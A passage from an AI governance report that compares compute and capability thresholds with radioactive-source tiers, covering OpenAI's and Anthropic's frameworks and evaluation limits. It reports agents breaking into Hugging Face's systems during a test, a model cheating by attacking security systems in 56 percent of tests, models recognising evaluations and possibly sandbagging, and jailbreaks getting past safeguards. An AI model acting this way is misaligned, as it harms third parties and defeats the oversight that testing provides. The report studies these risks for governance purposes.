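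Transformer defends compute thresholds by arguing that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The o1 example is partly consistent with this, since o3-mini only caught up with a larger model that already existed. If evaluators had found a dangerous skill in the larger model, they would have known to look for it in smaller ones. But a law that covers only models above the threshold doesn't require anyone to check the smaller ones. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps, provided the Commission acts quickly enough.

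### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI companies, regardless of the size of each model. The rules might cover a company based on its total annual spending on AI research or on computing. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI development, so regulators would have few companies to oversee.

Their proposal would avoid many disputes about how to count training compute. When a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, a regulator has to decide whether the repeated work counts. The regulator also has to decide whether to count the compute used when one model generates training data for another or helps to discover a more efficient design for it. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Companies would also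 have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

Some risks also have little to do with a particular finished model. An employee could steal a valuable training method or sabotage a company's safety systems. Rules for the company as a whole could cover these risks, as well as models it uses internally and never releases.

Ball had made a related point in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2024. American law regulates banks partly by size, and although this creates bad incentives, banks generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, so AI companies already want to use less of it, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so.

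Transformer had argued that compute tracks a model's performance more closely than spending does, and that several other possible tests, such as the number of users, come too late. The objection about timing doesn't apply to a company's annual spending, which regulators can know before a release. The objection about performance matters more, because a company can spend heavily on AI research without building an advanced model. A law would also have to define spending, and a conglomerate could move research between subsidiaries much as a developer could reclassify training runs.

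The proposal's main weakness is that it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because they are concerned with new risks at the frontier, where development costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. For those risks, their approach is probably better than a compute threshold alone. The proposal would do little about a dangerous capability once many small developers could reproduce it, but a fixed compute threshold would fail then too.

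California's law is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's revenue then determines how much it has to do. The state therefore still has to define training compute and deal with disputes over the definition.

### More models above the lines

Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold that once covered only a few models will eventually cover many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the industry's future computing power and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

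| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These counts are a better guide to the direction of the trend than to the number of models each law will cover. They may be too high, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe and the data include models that may not count as general-purpose. But the database also leaves out less notable models, and companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

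The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, Erben and colleagues recommend raising it tenfold, to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, that increase would offset only about a year and a half of growth.

An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. Ansari's September paper on inference still gives the threshold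 as 10²⁵.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is close to the number Erben and colleagues think regulators should examine. The drawback is that a model planned to be above the threshold could fall below it by release because a competitor had trained a much larger one.

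### The same capability for less compute

Better training methods, by contrast, let developers reach a given capability level with less compute, so a newer model can fall below a fixed threshold even if it is as capable as older models that were above it.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. The law journal article cites research suggesting that better methods are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. With a gain of g times a year, the compute needed after t years is the original amount divided by gᵗ. Here is what happens to a capability that needs exactly 10²⁵ FLOP when a regulator sets the line:

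| Years later | Compute needed with a threefold yearly gain | Compute needed with a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

With a threefold efficiency gain each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs 27 times less compute after three years. With a sixfold gain, it needs 216 times less, which is under 10²³ FLOP, the EU's usual line for treating a model as general-purpose at all. A developer that stayed just under 10²⁵ FLOP after those three years could build a model that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the threefold gain, or 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the sixfold gain.

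EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the three-year row roughly describes the end of 2026. The true figure depends on the capability. Researchers usually estimate efficiency from prediction errors or benchmark scores, and nobody has shown that the compute needed to train a model with the skills for a cyberattack or a biological weapon falls at the same rate. Still, even the slower estimate of 2.5 times a year compounds to about 16 times over three years.

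Whether the threshold should rise as training runs grow or fall as efficiency improves depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favors raising it. A threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon would have to fall tenfold about every two years if efficiency tripled each year, or every 15 months if it grew sixfold each year. The IAEA's D-values don't need this adjustment, because a becquerel of cesium-137 does no more harm now than it did in 2006.

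A lower threshold would cover far more developers, including many with little money and harmless models. Heim and Koessler mention pressures to raise and to lower the threshold but do not choose between them. A compute threshold can track frontier models or a fixed level of danger, but a regulator that wants to track both will need a second test.

### Compute spent when people use a model

Running a trained model is called inference. Reasoning models such as o1 give better answers when they have more time to work on a question, so whoever runs one can improve its results without further training. Ansari's paper on inference found that the EU threshold and the 2023 American order both ignored compute used for inference.

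Adding inference to the training total would not fix this. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An answer with a million tokens of working would take 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, and about 47 million such answers would equal the compute used in training. A popular model could eventually exceed that amount by answering harmless questions, while one long run by a skilled attacker would add almost nothing to the total.

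A more useful measure would be how much compute a model can spend on a single task and how much its performance improves as a result. Measuring this requires testing the model with different amounts of time, whereas training compute was attractive as a first filter because it could be calculated quickly. Transformer suggests keeping the compute threshold and also covering models with capabilities similar to those above it, as versions of SB 1047 did, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge".

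Barnett points out that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters, which governments could monitor. Companies that sell access to a model can also limit how long it works on each request. But neither the developer nor the regulator can set that limit for an open-weight model running on someone else's computers.

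## Capability thresholds at AI developers

A compute threshold can pick out models that deserve a closer look, but someone still has to test what they can do. Several AI developers have written policies that tie their precautions to the results of such tests. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's own safety policy does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

Under each of these policies, the developer names a harm, describes the ability that would let someone cause it, tests its models for that ability, and decides in advance which safeguards a positive result will require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its rules in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the company must take certain precautions.

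### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The IAEA's D-values leave out economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

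OpenAI currently sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
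| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

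A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI must protect it from theft while developing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until the company has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its list of tracked capabilities to a separate group that it studies but monitors less closely. It said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that it would give nuclear risks priority over radiological ones.

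OpenAI tests a model by trying to measure the most a determined attacker could get out of it. Testers use the model's most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. The questions about biological weapons cover five stages, from the original idea to the release. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it.

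OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, can ask for slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The group then makes a "holistic judgment" and sends its recommendations on safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. A committee of the board oversees the process. A test score therefore leads to a discussion among executives, whereas a radiation meter reading can settle whether a source is over the limit.

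### Anthropic's known and novel weapons

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its current policy has separate thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The danger is that many more people could carry out a familiar kind of attack. CB-2 concerns weapons that nobody has made before, with which a few skilled people could carry out a much worse attack.

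In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts a substantial amount of time. gentic.news reports that Anthropic also placed the next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, above CB-1 but below CB-2. The company still added protections against the risks covered by both thresholds.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first had to use its Critical level in August 2026, for Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions, and paused any internal work with Astra that did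 not yet meet the stricter rules.

OpenAI was already dealing with a serious accident from July, when agents running on another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

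OpenAI gave Astra the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

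Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. This evidence closely fits the wording of the Critical threshold, although "many" critical systems is a vague standard and the public account describes only a few.

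OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got access to its full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some attempts still got past the model, OpenAI also screens requests with separate software and monitors suspicious accounts.

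In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI did slow down, to its own disadvantage, but it was writing the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. The 2025 text leaves the Critical safeguards to be specified later, so outsiders had no earlier standard against which to check OpenAI's decision that Astra's safeguards were good enough.

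On 27 October, eight weeks after the designation, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) described a second Critical model. Terra costs half as much as the model it replaced, and OpenAI released it to everyone on ChatGPT's paid Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, with the protections it had built for Astra.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they depend on the hazard itself, and Terra illustrates this. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as Astra on a set of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. If a cheap model that can break into computers took little compute to train, a compute threshold might miss it, but a capability threshold covers it as long as someone runs the right test.

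### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has made the division between users more visible by giving each version its own name. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for users Anthropic has approved. A security researcher with access to Mythos might get a full answer to a question that Fable would not fully answer for a student.

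What a person can do with such a model depends on its abilities, the safeguards around it, and who that person is. A developer can therefore sell a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, and still let hospitals or software companies use its full abilities to find their own weaknesses. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

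That holds only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters), anyone can run a private copy and train it further until it stops refusing. The copy has no screening software unless the user installs it, and the developer has no account to suspend.

Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights of an existing model counts as a change that may require a new assessment, and testers should then try retraining the model as an attacker would. Releasing an open-weight model is close to all or nothing, because the developer can't give defenders the full abilities and everyone else a restricted version. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can retrain it too, which is why both companies set rules on security as well as release.

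### How hard the measurement is

A model can answer written questions about biology well and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. The most direct test is to give some beginners the model and see whether they do better at the bench than beginners without it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

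| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

Those completion rates represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the models made no visible difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

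That range includes both a moderate handicap and a large advantage. So few people finished that a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the completion rate more often than not. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in a summer. It can't show whether they crossed a threshold like CB-1, because "significantly help" is not defined numerically, and it is unclear whether a 40 percent rise, for example, would count.

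The trial also measured models that were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would get the results after its competitors had moved on to the next model.

Developers often respond to this uncertainty by assigning a level as a precaution. gentic.news notes that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure the model needed them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 on the same basis, and used similar reasoning in its August announcement about Astra.

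This is the right way to err when a missed danger could be catastrophic, but in practice it replaces the written threshold with the point at which testers can no longer be confident that a model is safe. As tests become too easy, more models will reach that point. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

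Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

Models can also recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a group of humans and 50 percent for guessing. Those models are more than a year old. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its analysis that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

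A model that knows it is being tested might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or by assuming the highest ability that the model might plausibly have. It is harder to correct for a model that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. After the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with tempting chances to cheat by attacking security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI believes better training explains the difference, and it may be right, but Astra would have produced the same result if it had recognized the test.

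### Working back from an acceptable risk

Both companies describe their thresholds in words, and neither derives them from a stated probability of disaster. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argue for deciding how much added risk is too much before setting capability thresholds, because a capability matters for the harm it makes more likely. For example, a company might set a limit, in percentage points, on how much its model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a certain amount.

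They suggest that a company use that figure to choose its capability thresholds, and then base its everyday decisions on those thresholds. They do not suggest comparing each new model directly with the figure, because nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. They also think regulators are better placed than companies to say how much risk the public should accept.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggests setting Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold, or another company's equivalent, at the highest risk to society that regulators elsewhere tolerate, and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. If a company chose 1 in 10,000 a year for ASL-4, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million. Both figures are for the risk before any safeguards. The paper's range of tolerances runs from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 10 billion, so the choice of tolerance could change the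 thresholds by a factor of a million.

A hypothetical calculation shows how a risk limit becomes a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year of a mass-casualty attack, and experts think that ten groups a year would seriously try one with the model's help. If N is the number of groups and Δp is the increase in each group's chance of success, the added risk is roughly:

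N × Δp = 10 × Δp

The model would stay within the limit only if it raised each group's chance by no more than 1 in 100,000. A laboratory trial with 153 people cannot detect a change anywhere near that small, so experts would have to estimate the change from easier tasks and guesses about attackers.

This is a serious practical problem, but it does not defeat the argument. Companies already make these guesses when they call an ability "meaningful" or a safeguard "sufficient". If they wrote the numbers down, critics could dispute the number of attackers separately from the strength of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (ailabwatch) complains that OpenAI's 2025 document does not specify how confident the company must be in its safeguards, and so is not much of a commitment. A stated risk level would supply part of what is missing.

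### Late results, judged by the developer

Developers can't apply a capability threshold until they have a model to test, a weakness that compute thresholds don't share. OpenAI found out about Astra during development, when staff were already using it internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage during a test, before any release, and ran on a model that OpenAI had not designated Critical. Testing earlier in training helps, but by then the developer has a partly trained model that someone could steal or that could escape its test environment.

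The developer also usually chooses the test, runs it and interprets the result. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the lapses posed minimal risk. It fixed the late testing partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses, but outsiders would probably not have known about them if it hadn't.

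Outside checks have since increased. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In November METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, in the April 2026 version, was double the 2018 to 2024 rate of progress, though the two measurements may use different baselines. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress and might not recognize this in time.

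A company can also rewrite its own rules. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced much of this with published safety goals and regular risk reports, and dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's approach to AI legislation, says the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

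Anthropic has a reasonable case for some of this. A single company that stops while its rivals continue may not make the world safer, and a sharp threshold is a poor guide if tests can't clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones. In April Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It later used that freedom to delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. But a company can pause without a policy that permits it. The old rule was valuable because it could have forced Anthropic to stop when stopping was expensive.

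OpenAI's framework has its own exception, which lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold and called the change a clarification. The earlier text concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of policy changes. Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

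Two weeks later, in its report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. The new definition may well describe the danger better, and Anthropic protected the model against both risks anyway. But when a company redefines a threshold shortly before applying it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model would have crossed the old one.

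Common thresholds would reduce this problem, since no company could change them alone. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed some in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each of a series of levels, which OpenAI would base mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of n positions, then:

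perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and the same way of dividing it into tokens. But it doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, so a threshold based on it would lose the main advantage of testing for a dangerous ability. It would have much the same weakness as a threshold based on training compute, to which perplexity is closely related. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,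 acknowledges that the values are difficult to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

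## Which features of the radioactive-materials tiers carry over to AI

Researchers looking for ways to regulate AI have often turned to nuclear technology, but mostly to bombs and power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or rules. They cover the first years of the atomic age, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation borrow mainly from reactor safety and other high-risk industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel for the liability of AI developers.

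The most detailed comparison of quantities is with uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, AI chips to centrifuges, and a data center to an enrichment plant. It argues that governments could track chips much as inspectors account for nuclear material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium.

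The tiers for radioactive sources let millions of people own small amounts and concentrate regulators' effort on the largest. That is closer to the purpose of AI thresholds than nonproliferation rules are, since those try to keep a technology in few hands. No title on Hatz's list concerns the tiers, so the feature-by-feature comparison below is this report's own, though a similar one may exist elsewhere. Hatz argues that such comparisons are useful even where they fail, because it helps to know which successful nuclear rules would not work for AI.

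### From an amount to a harm

In its simplest form, the IAEA's calculation of a D-value is a single division:

D = reference dose ÷ dose per becquerel

The same calculation for AI would need a figure for harm per FLOP. Scaling laws cover the first step by relating compute to a model's prediction errors. Nobody has a comparable law relating prediction errors to the ability to build a weapon, or that ability to the number of people hurt. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

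However, D-values are less certain than they look. The figure for americium depends on an assumption about how much dust people inhale, and the agency set most of its category boundaries by judgment. In comments on a draft report for California, the legal research institute LawAI similarly says that policymakers rarely find a clear change at "some talismanic number", but that governments still use numerical thresholds in every other field.

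That is a good defense of having some threshold, but the calculation is still missing. A critic of the americium figure can dispute the share of dust that people inhale and recalculate the D-value, whereas the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has no equivalent step to correct.

The lower American threshold for models trained on biological sequences was the closest AI equivalent to a separate value for each radionuclide. It was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The D-values of cobalt-60 and tritium differ by a factor of about 67,000, which the IAEA can derive from the radiation each material emits. The 2023 order did not specify any injury or scenario that would explain its factor of a thousand. And while two cobalt-60 sources with the same activity emit the same radiation, two developers can get very different abilities from 10²³ operations, depending on their data and methods.

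An AI regulator can follow the IAEA's order of work by naming a harm, describing how someone would cause it, and then asking what help a model would have to give. Koessler and colleagues similarly propose deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. The IAEA's practice of keeping the lowest result from its scenarios also carries over. If a model is harmless in biology but dangerous in hacking, the hacking result should decide its tier.

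### Adding up small amounts

Two identical cesium sources in a pocket give twice the dose of one, which is why regulators can add up fractions of a limit. Compute doesn't add up in this way across separate models. If a company trains ten models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, adding the fractions would put the company at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although each model was trained with only a tenth of that.

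Even within one model, the effect of training compute is far from proportional. Suppose a model's prediction error scales as C^(−0.05), where C is its training compute. Doubling C would then lower the error by only about 3 percent.

Regulators still need a rule for adding up compute. Without one, a developer could split a training project into several runs and report each separately, much as customers once filled a device with sources that were each exempt. Erben and colleagues therefore pair their proposed counting rule with guidance on merged models and on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

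For both radioactive materials and AI compute, adding up the quantities is easy, and the disputes are about which ones to count together. The NRC adds nearby radioactive sources together if a thief could reach them all by breaching one barrier. An AI regulator has to decide whether several computations contributed to the same model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of those arguments by adding up a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. That resembles a limit on all the radioactive material a laboratory stores on its premises. The total indicates how much the company could do, but it is a poor guide to any particular model.

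The harm from several models is also hard to add up. A second model with the same hacking skills gives little extra help to an attacker who already has the first, but it may add a great deal of harm if it reaches people who couldn't get the first.

### Decay and progress

The formula for radioactive decay has a rough counterpart in AI, but it describes growth instead of decay. If training methods improve g-fold each year, each training operation becomes twice as effective every ln 2 ÷ ln g years.

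Published estimates of g put that doubling time anywhere from about two to nine months, so nobody can adjust a compute threshold as precisely as a hospital can correct for radioactive decay. Physicists know the half-life of cesium-137 to within 1 percent, which lets a hospital calculate today how much activity its irradiator will have in 2050.

A regulator can leave a table of radioactive materials unchanged for decades, and the NRC still uses exempt quantities from 1970, but a compute threshold needs a review date. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when people obtain a capability more than whether they do, and that society should use the extra time to prepare. Heim and Koessler note that better preparation could justify a higher threshold, because the same model would then do less harm.

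As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, enforcement also gets harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements on AI hardware. They expect that inspectors could keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones, but that finding hidden data centers would eventually become infeasible. Satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but its survey of large data centers located only 15 percent of the chips.

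Radioactive sources are easier to find than AI chips, at least at close range. The search crew in Western Australia detected an 8-millimeter capsule from a moving vehicle because it emitted gamma rays. An AI chip emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics at a border crossing.

### Distributors, developers and downloaders

The NRC puts nearly all the duties for smoke detectors on the companies that make or import them, because it can't supervise every household. The same reasoning applies to AI, because advanced models have few developers and a great many users, and the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

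For smoke detectors, this works because the product stays much as the company made it. A homeowner who breaks one open gets at most a microcurie of americium and has no way to make more. But someone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to remove its refusals or add new skills. Weights can also be copied, unlike radioactive sources, so the developer can't recall them or know how many people have them.

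Someone who has a model's weights no longer needs the compute that went into training it. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious parallel to this in nuclear proliferation, where someone with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

People who download a model can also do damage by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it. Standard tests often failed to reveal the change. Özcan and her co-authors also doubt that license terms offer much protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly adapted its models for military purposes.

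The distributor's license is therefore a good pattern for models that developers run on their own computers. For open-weight models, it works only if the developer tests the model after removing every safeguard that users could remove. Companies that retrain a model extensively would also have to take on some duties, which the EU's one-third rule is meant to impose.

### The foil and the safeguard

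The principle that form and use can change a tier carries over to AI. The americium in a smoke detector is exempt because it is contained in foil and because of how it is used, and Los Alamos National Laboratory excludes smoke detectors from its program for recovering unwanted sources. Anthropic similarly splits one model into Fable and Mythos, each with its own set of safeguards.

The foil is a more dependable barrier than a model's safeguards. A manufacturer can test the foil on prototypes, because heat and impact will affect later units in much the same way. Attackers keep inventing new ways around a model's safeguards, so a test from last month may already be out of date. If the foil does fail, the small quantity of americium still limits the harm.

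A dangerous model behind safeguards is more like a hospital's blood irradiator, which is safe only while the hospital maintains its alarms and vets its staff. A developer such as OpenAI likewise has to screen requests and monitor accounts for as long as it offers the model. Hosting such a model is therefore best compared to holding a specific license with added security, even if anyone can buy a subscription.

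Some researchers are trying to build protection into the weights, which would be closer to a foil. Their methods include making a model resist retraining, encrypting its parameters, and removing dangerous knowledge from it. Özcan and her co-authors think these methods are promising but still at an early stage.

### Compute to select, capability to decide

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three positions on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them if regulators design them well, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Bommasani suggests that a threshold based on both compute and test results might improve on either alone.

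Most combined designs use compute to select models for testing, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the regulator could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

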